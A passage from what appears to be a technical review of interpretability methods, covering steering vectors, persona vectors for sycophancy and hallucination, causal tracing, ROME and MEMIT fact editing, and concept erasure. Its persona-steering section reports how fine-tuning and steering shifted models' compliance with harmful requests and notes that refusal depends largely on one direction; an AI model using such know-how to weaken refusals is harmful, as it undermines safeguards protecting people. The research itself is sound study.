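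On a new prompt with $h = (0.8, 1)$, the agreement and warning scores are both 0.8. Adding the vector changes $h$ to $(2.8, 0)$, which raises the agreement score to 2.8 as intended but also lowers the warning score to $-0.7$, so the model becomes more agreeable and stops giving the warning.

Some of this side effect comes from the examples, since the honest ones had a higher second coordinate. Better-matched examples might give the vector $(2,0)$, but adding it would still lower the warning score, from 0.8 to 0.3, because both scores depend on the first coordinate. At $\alpha = 1$ the warning still appears, so a tester would not notice the drop. At $\alpha = 2$ the activation is $(4.8, 1)$, the warning score is $-0.2$, and the warning disappears. The vector $(2, 0.5)$ would raise agreement by the same amount and leave the warning score at 0.8, but a researcher would have to know about the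 warning score to choose it.

Adding $\alpha v$ changes any linear readout $r^\top h$ by $\alpha\, r^\top v$, so it changes every readout whose direction $r$ is not at right angles to $v$. *PERSONA* (2026) gives an example: a vector for nervousness raised a model's nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) suggests that steering methods reduce capability more when their vectors overlap more with directions the model uses for other tasks.

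### Strength, fluency and lost ability

Even moderate steering can make a model worse at other tasks. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, so guessing would give the right answer a probability of 0.5. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability the model gave the right answer from 0.63 to 0.58. They did not consider the change significant, but it removes more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

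Stronger steering can make the text incoherent. In one test, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. All 313 replies were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3, and only four at strength 5. Less coherent text also tends to be less accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that two Llama models with steered autoencoder features got 30–35% of questions right when their answers were least coherent and 70–90% when they were most coherent. Hard questions could have lowered both coherence and accuracy, so the correlation does not prove that steering caused all of the errors.

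Standard benchmarks may not detect the damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), a common test of instruction-following did not detect the early loss of coherence in Qwen2.5-7B. The text also lost coherence sooner when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it.

How well steering works also depends on the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering worked well for personality traits but badly for imitating public figures, which requires facts about the person. Average coherence across all behaviours was 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt.

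More selective methods can reduce the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared uniform steering with two more targeted variants on Qwen3.6-27B. As the strength increased, uniform steering moved the activations further and the text became less coherent. The targeted variants moved the activations much less.

### What a successful vector leaves open

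If adding a sycophancy vector makes a model more sycophantic, the later layers respond to that direction. But when the model is sycophantic without steering, its activations may hardly vary along that direction. The vector may also work through a normally dormant pathway, as can happen with patching. Keeping the intervention small does not rule this out, because according to *Whose Effect Is It?*, an edit no larger than the natural difference between two activations can switch on such a pathway.

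Different vectors can also produce similar changes in behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector built to target sycophancy with existing vectors that represent the difference between a model playing a role and its usual behaviour. Some of the role vectors reduced sycophancy about as well as the targeted one. A reduction could therefore come from changing a representation of sycophancy or from making the model more critical in general.

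Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect many equivalent vectors. For small $\alpha$, steering changes the output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each score responds to each entry of the activation. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

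$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and researchers cannot distinguish $v$ from $v + v_0$ by looking at the output. However, $J$ differs between prompts, so a $v_0$ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. They added random directions at right angles to steering vectors for five traits and found negligible differences in the output. But most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have little effect anyway. More strikingly, two methods produced sentiment vectors that had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but led to similar outputs. That could mean that very different vectors steer equally well, or that neither vector had much effect.

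Failing to find a vector that changes a behaviour does not prove that the model lacks a direction for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait for which the standard method could not extract a working vector, but a vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model worked.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

As the "cat" and "happy" example showed, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that steers best.

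Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference with a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction tilts away from noisy dimensions, as a good probe does. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the plain difference in means. A vector can seem to steer well just because it disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

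In three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 96–98%, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. But when used for steering, the best truthfulness probe had only 21–64% as much effect as the difference in means. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. This gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The best direction for steering was still closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

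We cannot predict how well a detecting direction will steer a model from its angle to a known steering direction alone. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated fake cases from real ones but controlled hallucination poorly. The cosine similarity between the detecting and steering directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and it did not predict which behaviours researchers could steer.

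The same problem affects features from sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One input feature in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". Amplifying an output feature for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored highly in both roles, and output features were mostly in later layers.

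Arad and colleagues then discarded features that had little effect on the output. Their scores on a steering benchmark were two to three times higher than the benchmark's creators had reported for autoencoders, though part of the gain came from other differences in the set-up. In Arad and colleagues' own experiments, discarding these features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

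Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) looks at what a feature connects to in later layers. It describes two features that both respond to "green" and make green-related words more likely. When the model had to name the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other left it unchanged. The second feature connected mostly to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and inhibiting it did change the answer when the model had to give the code for green.

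To test whether connections help predict steering in general, Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could steer the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to steer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature and 0.381 when it also saw the feature's downstream connections. Adding the words that each feature makes more likely improved the score to 0.355. The test was small and the results are preliminary, and even the best score was closer to guessing than to perfect.

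### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. To build one, they have a model answer questions under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it, then subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it while the model runs. In preventative steering, they add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it.

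Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested both uses on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Trait scores in the original models ranged from 4% to 34%, and subtracting the vectors at the highest strength brought them below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they suppressed hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40%.

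The task was harder for preventative steering because the fine-tuning data taught the models the trait. Without steering, trait scores after fine-tuning were 89–100%. At the highest strength, preventative steering reduced them to 28–76% for sycophancy and 70–95% for hallucination. The models' text stayed coherent, and scores on a general-knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased.

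Preventative steering had a much larger effect on safety. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Steering reduced the success rate of these requests from 61% to 22% in Llama, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% in the two Qwen models. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination vector may overlap with directions that affect refusal. But they did not test random vectors of the same size, so any large disturbance during fine-tuning might have had some of the same effect. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, harmful requests succeeded more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%) and less often on another.

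Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction.

Reducing an unwanted trait does not necessarily produce the desired behaviour. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) examined how often a model challenged users when it should have. Steering against the sycophancy persona vector raised this rate only from 16% to 20%. A vector built from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, but it also raised the rate of unnecessary challenges from 1% to 5%.

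### Steering along a curve

Adding a vector moves the activation in a straight line, which can be a problem when a model represents related concepts along a curve. For example, language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre and not close to any day, although Tuesday and Wednesday lie between the two on the circle.

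In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving an activation in Llama 3.1 8B along a straight line with moving it along a curve. They averaged the activations for each day of the week and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they moved the activation along the curve, the model's answer shifted through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. Over four tasks involving weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the straight line.

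Some of this advantage comes from the method, because the curve passes through the average activations for the days in between. The result is still evidence that the shape matters to the model's behaviour. When Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, the ones they found were closer to the curve than to the straight line.

This method requires labelled examples and a known order, such as the order of the days of the week. A trait like sycophancy has no such order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the shape without labelled averages. It reliably moved the model to the target answer on four arithmetic tasks. However, its path was more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

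*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to behavioural traits. The method maps the activation into a space where curved patterns become straighter, adds the steering vector there and maps the result back. It then restores whatever part of the original activation the mapping lost. This worked better than straight-line steering on several traits in two small models, but needed more computation for each token. In artificial data, the advantage was greatest when the activations lay on a strongly curved surface.

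## Does editing a fact show where the model stores it?

Editing a fact successfully does not by itself show where the model stores it. A block can control an answer without having stored it, as the Darrieux example showed, and the same edit often works in many different layers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLP blocks in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, rewrote facts there, and took the edits' success as confirmation that these blocks store the facts. Later experiments confirmed that such edits work but provided little evidence that the edited blocks store the facts.

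### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses a damaged version of the same prompt instead of a second prompt. It takes three runs. In the first, called the clean run, the researcher runs the model normally on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and records its activations at every layer and token. The model predicts "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. This obscures the subject of the sentence, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely. In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.923 to 0.001.

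The restored run uses the same noise, but at one chosen layer and token the researcher puts back the activation from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. The indirect effect of that activation is

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o),$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where restoring the activation brings the answer back.

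Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as we would expect just before the model makes its prediction.

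A further test supports the role of the MLP blocks. The researchers restored an activation but kept the MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. The model therefore needs the middle MLP blocks to process the subject in order to answer.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. To test this, they tried to write new facts into a single block.

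### How ROME rewrites a fact

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes $W$, the second weight matrix of an MLP block. The neuron activations that enter $W$ form a vector $k$, called the key, and the block adds $Wk$, called the value, to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention.

The columns of $K$ are the keys that the block already handles, and the columns of $V$ are their values. ROME assumes that the trained matrix $W$ minimizes the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. To insert a new fact, the researcher needs a matrix $W + \Delta$ that returns a new value $v_*$ for the subject's key $k_*$ and changes the outputs for existing keys as little as possible.

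Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the change needed in the value. Because $W$ already minimises the error, adding $\Delta$ increases it by exactly $\|\Delta K\|^2$. Minimising this increase subject to $\Delta k_* = r$ gives the condition $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$ and $\Lambda$ is an unknown vector. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and using $\Delta k_* = r$ to find $\Lambda$ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

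This is one column vector times one row vector, which is why the edit is called "rank-one". Nobody has a full list of the keys a block handles, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Suppose $W$ and $C$ are both the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, the subject's key is $(1,0)$ and the new value is $(0,2)$. The block currently returns $(1,0)$ for this key, so $r = (0,2) - (1,0) = (-1,2)$, and

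$$W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix returns $(0,2)$ for the key $(1,0)$, as intended. It still returns $(0,1)$ for the key $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to the subject's key. But a third key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, overlaps with the subject's key, and the edit changed its value from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0,2)$, the same value as the edited subject's. If this key belonged to another landmark, the edit would also have changed what the model retrieves about that landmark.

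The matrix $C$ helps to protect keys that occur often. Suppose keys along $(0.6, 0.8)$ are so common that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4.24 & 4.32\\ 4.32 & 6.76\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same edit then moves the value for $(0.6, 0.8)$ only to about $(0.51, 0.98)$. But it moves the value for the rarer key $(0,1)$, which did not change before, to about $(0.64, -0.28)$.

The update can become very large if the denominator $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is too small. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for exploring edits, shows this happening when GPT-2 XL is edited to place China in Antarctica. The denominator was about a thousand times below its normal range and the size of the update about a thousand times above. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 50-fold. Earlier researchers had found that this happens when the subject is a single token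 at the start of the prompt, and a corrected version of ROME avoids it.

### Where the new value comes from

To find $k_*$, Meng and colleagues put short random texts before the subject's name and average the resulting keys at the name's last token. They then use gradient descent to find $v_*$, an output of the block that makes the model give the new answer. They also penalise changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after they edit its city.

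An edit is weak evidence about where the model stores a fact, because the search for $v_*$ uses all the later layers to find an output that will produce the new answer. The search would work equally well in a block that had contributed nothing to the old answer, provided that the later layers respond to that block's output.

The edits themselves worked well. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL, and the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered this figure to 40.4%. The next section covers how far an edited model draws the right conclusions from its new fact.

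Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and those at layer 18 carried over best to rephrased prompts. These locations roughly matched the average tracing map, and they took this as evidence that they had correctly identified where and how the model stores facts.

A successor called MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the required changes as the columns of $R$, its update for one layer is

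$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones instead of forcing an exact match. In the earlier example with $C$ equal to the identity, this formula would move the value for $(1,0)$ only halfway to its target, to $(0.5, 1)$. Researchers can scale $C$ to give the old facts more or less weight. MEMIT also spreads the change over several MLP layers. It starts with the lowest layer, gives each layer a roughly equal share of the remaining change, and recalculates the keys after each step.

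### Do tracing results predict where edits succeed?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and an edit works by replacing what is stored, edits should work better in layers with larger tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this separately for each fact. A match between averages, like the one Meng and colleagues found, could hide differences in which layers individual facts trace to.

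They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLP blocks around a layer as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They then applied ROME at that layer and calculated a rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

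where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.91, for example, gives a score of 0.9. They repeated this at nine layers, from the first to the last.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained.

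| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer an edit changed, knowing the tracing effect barely helps us predict whether the edit worked. ROME and MEMIT usually edit within layers 4–9, and edits there still worked for many facts whose largest tracing effects were in other layers.

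The figure for the choice of layer needs some care because most of the variation must come from failures at the last layer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation in success for tracing to predict.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given other results from the same study. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of editing success, including tests on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of using noise.

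They also tried editing tasks that were closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for tracing to explain. The tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came from a task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name. Tracing added 3 points there, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

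Tracing was still useful for choosing the token. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens, as the tracing maps suggested. Hase and colleagues caution that they studied only short English statements of fact and two fairly small models.

### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

The edit may outweigh the old fact in the residual stream without removing it. Suppose the MLP block in layer 18 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and we edit layer 6 so that it adds 5 to the score for "Paris". If nothing else changes, the model now answers "Paris", even though layer 18 still adds 3 to the score for "Seattle".

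Hase and colleagues similarly propose that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They leave the question open.

Benz and colleagues converted the residual stream of GPT-2 XL into word predictions at each layer to see when an answer first appeared. For "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model's top prediction became "South", as in "South Africa", at layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. The edited model therefore reached its answer much sooner, and perhaps by a different route. Editing at layer 7, which causal tracing would have picked for this fact, gave similar results. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that ROME adds a strong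 new signal instead of replacing the old memory.

### Tracing and editing in newer experiments

Park and Jo extended the comparison to masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps and can use the text on both sides of a gap. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The largest early effects were again in the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name, but were weaker than in comparable models that generate text from left to right.

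To find the best place to edit, Park and Jo applied MEMIT to every run of four consecutive layers. They compared how the layers ranked by editing success and by tracing effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effects were small.

Poor measurement does not explain the low figure for Dream. Park and Jo also located facts by switching off MLP blocks and by using gradients, and both sets of results correlated at 0.98 with those from tracing. The methods agreed on which layers mattered for recall, but edits also worked in other layers.

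The result for LLaDA is consistent with that of Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo compared average curves across layers, using different facts for tracing and editing, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps predict how well editing it will work. Averages can agree closely even if tracing is useless for individual facts. Since agreement also varied between models, Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them out.

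An edit at a good location can still fail for other reasons. In LLaDA, 27% of edits succeeded when the new answer was four tokens long, compared with 92% when it was one token long. The search for the new value had covered only the state in which the whole answer was masked, but LLaDA fills in a long answer gradually. Including partly filled answers in the search raised the success rate to 73%, with the same layers edited.

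Tracing can also give different results for the same fact. Benz and colleagues traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL, all of which the model completed with "Paris":

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest trace |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

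Tracing peaked at layer 18 for one prompt about the Space Needle and at layer 14 for another. If the peak marked where the weights store the fact, rewording the prompt should not move it, because the weights are the same for every prompt. The peak may have moved because the model recalls the fact differently when the wording changes, or because the tracing curve has a broad top whose highest point shifts easily. Benz and colleagues present these as exploratory cases and note that the layers tended to fall in the same region of the model. Tracing may therefore be better at identifying a region than a single layer.

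Training experiments suggest yet another place to write facts. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 associations between subjects and objects. They froze the original weights and trained small additional matrices, either in all the layers or only in an early, middle or late group. Of the three groups, training the late layers worked best and training the early layers worked poorly. Training all the layers worked better still, and the model then answered 89.6% of direct and rephrased questions correctly. The additional matrices affect how the model processes every token, whereas ROME targets one subject's key. The result therefore shows that the best place to write a fact depends on the method, not that ROME should edit late layers.

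### Three meanings of "localised"

Researchers who say that knowledge is localised can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Representational localisation means we can recover the information from a small part of the network, such as a few neurons or one layer, and a probe can provide evidence of this. Causal localisation means intervening on a small part changes whether the model expresses the knowledge, which is what causal tracing tests. Editable localisation means we can change the knowledge by altering a restricted set of weights while leaving other knowledge alone. To show that one set of weights is special in this sense, researchers also have to try comparable edits elsewhere in the network.

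The three methods could each identify a different layer for Danielle Darrieux. A probe might detect "French" at layer 3 from the spelling of her name. Tracing might show that the model's answer depends on the activation at layer 15. An edit at layer 6 might then make the model answer "English". These results would be compatible because each method tests something different.

Tracing restores activations rather than weights, so it can also identify a layer that doesn't store the fact. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 may bring back "French" even if a block in layer 8 retrieved the fact and layer 15 only passed it on. Restoring only MLP outputs narrows down the location, but researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once because restoring one has too small an effect.

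The size of the region can also depend on how researchers describe the network. The same fact can be localised in a few features of a sparse autoencoder and spread over thousands of neurons.

### When interpretable features do guide an edit

Knowing what part of a network represents can still help researchers to edit it. The best example here is PISCES, a method for removing a whole concept, such as golf or Harry Potter, from a model's weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. The output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons,

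$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is a fixed vector of weights that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Since the output is a combination of these vectors, a sparse autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can also split each $v_i$ into features.

To find the features for golf, the researchers convert each feature into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. They keep the features whose highest or lowest scores belong mostly to words about golf, and check the selection by hand. They then look for neurons in whose vectors these features are strong. For example, if a feature's highest strength in any neuron's vector were 10, a threshold of 0.4 would mean editing every vector in which its strength is at least 4. They set the feature to a negative value, such as −20, in those vectors and put the rebuilt vectors back into the model.

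Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with other methods by removing 11 concepts from two models. The other methods included MEMIT; RMU, which fine-tunes a model with an emphasis on its internal representations; and ELM, which trains a small update based on the model's output probabilities. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, leaving out passages that answered the test questions.

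| Model | Method | Removed concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Removed concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
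| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES removed the concepts about as well as the best alternative in each model. It had clearer advantages in Gemma, where it did less damage to similar topics, and in Llama, where less of the removed knowledge returned. In Gemma, MEMIT let as little knowledge return as PISCES did, but it badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

Across the 11 concepts in Gemma, the better the chosen features matched the concept, the less the model could still answer about it (a correlation of −0.72, though from a small sample). PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and less well for uranium, which had none. Hase and colleagues looked for this kind of relationship between tracing and editing and did not find it. One reason for the difference may be that PISCES selects features by the words they make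 more or less likely, so the selection is based directly on what the weights write, whereas tracing finds activations that matter on one prompt and researchers must then guess which weights to change.

Even so, PISCES does not establish that the model stored the concept in the edited vectors. Setting a feature to a negative value removes it and also makes the neurons push the output away from the concept. This could suppress knowledge that remains elsewhere, including in the attention heads, which PISCES does not edit. The fine-tuning results suggest that some knowledge did remain, because accuracy returned to between half and two thirds of its original level even though the training text did not contain the answers.

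*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) also found a smaller advantage for PISCES in removing concepts. It tested the method on eight concepts, with settings chosen using multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions about the removed concepts, accuracy with PISCES was 6.5 in Gemma and 5.3 in Llama, compared with 8.2 and 4.8 with RMU. The paper proposes removing concepts through the embeddings instead, which turn tokens into vectors before the first layer.

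## Does an edited model treat the new fact as true?

An edited model usually gives the new answer when asked directly, but it often fails to apply the new fact elsewhere. It may give the same answer to a negated question, judge the new fact to be false, or state the fact and then take it back. Training a model on thousands of documents that treat the fact as true has more thorough effects than rewriting a few weights directly, but it works less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge.

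### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers usually give an edit three scores. Efficacy, or reliability, is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt the edit targeted. The paraphrase score, or generality, is how often it gives that answer to reworded versions of the prompt. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France should still do so after an edit to another fact.

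Many researchers count an edit as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. By that standard, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer, "English", a probability of 3% and the old answer, "French", 2%, even if the model would write something else.

In the efficacy and paraphrase tests, the right answer is always the one the researchers wrote into the model. A model that said "English" after every mention of Danielle Darrieux would score perfectly on both. Locality tests would not reveal this behaviour, because their prompts are about other subjects.

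### Asking what the answer is not

Liu and colleagues looked for this failure in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with nine editing methods, including MEMIT and a newer method called AlphaEdit. They wrote 2,000 facts from each of four datasets into the models in batches of 100. They compared the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with the same prompt ending in "is not". After an edit to "English", the model should answer "English" to the first prompt but not to the second. They also made the opposite edit, that her mother tongue is *not* English, and tried both prompts again. Finally, they asked the model whether the new fact was true or false.

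The table gives the results for MEMIT as percentages. The first four columns of figures show how often the model's answer exactly matched the edit target, and the last shows how often the model judged the new fact to be true.

| Model | Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" (should be low) | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" (should be low) | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
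| Llama | CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| | ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| | Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| | MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen | CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| | ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
| | Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 13.6 |
| | MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 14.9 |

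The other methods had the same weakness. On CounterFact in Llama, the nine methods scored 95.6–98.4% on the ordinary prompt and 66.9–76.7% on the negated one.

This is partly because these methods act at the last token of the subject's name. In a left-to-right model, the activations there cannot depend on later words, so the edit adds the same vector to the residual stream whether the prompt ends in "is" or "is not". Only later computation could take the "not" into account, and the search for the new value did not require this.

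Editing may not cause all of the failure, because unedited models can also ignore a "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) scores models on how often they repeat their original answer to a negated question. Liu and colleagues do not report how often their unedited models completed "is not" with "French", so we cannot tell how much of the failure the edits caused. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited models seldom gave the target after "is not", although Liu and colleagues describe all nine methods as collapsing on all four datasets.

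In the true-or-false test, accuracy was lower than efficacy in 67 of the 72 combinations of method, dataset and model. The scoring exaggerates this gap somewhat because Liu and colleagues left out facts that the model judged true both before and after the edit but kept those that went from true to false. The test also surrounded each statement with instructions, which alone can weaken an edit.

### Letting the model finish its answer

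Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits work in ordinary question answering. They built a dataset called QAEdit from three existing question sets, edited models to correct answers they had got wrong, and had another language model judge the full replies. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. A form of fine-tuning scored highest, at 61.1%, and ROME scored 58.5%. Average scores across three models also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an older dataset, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

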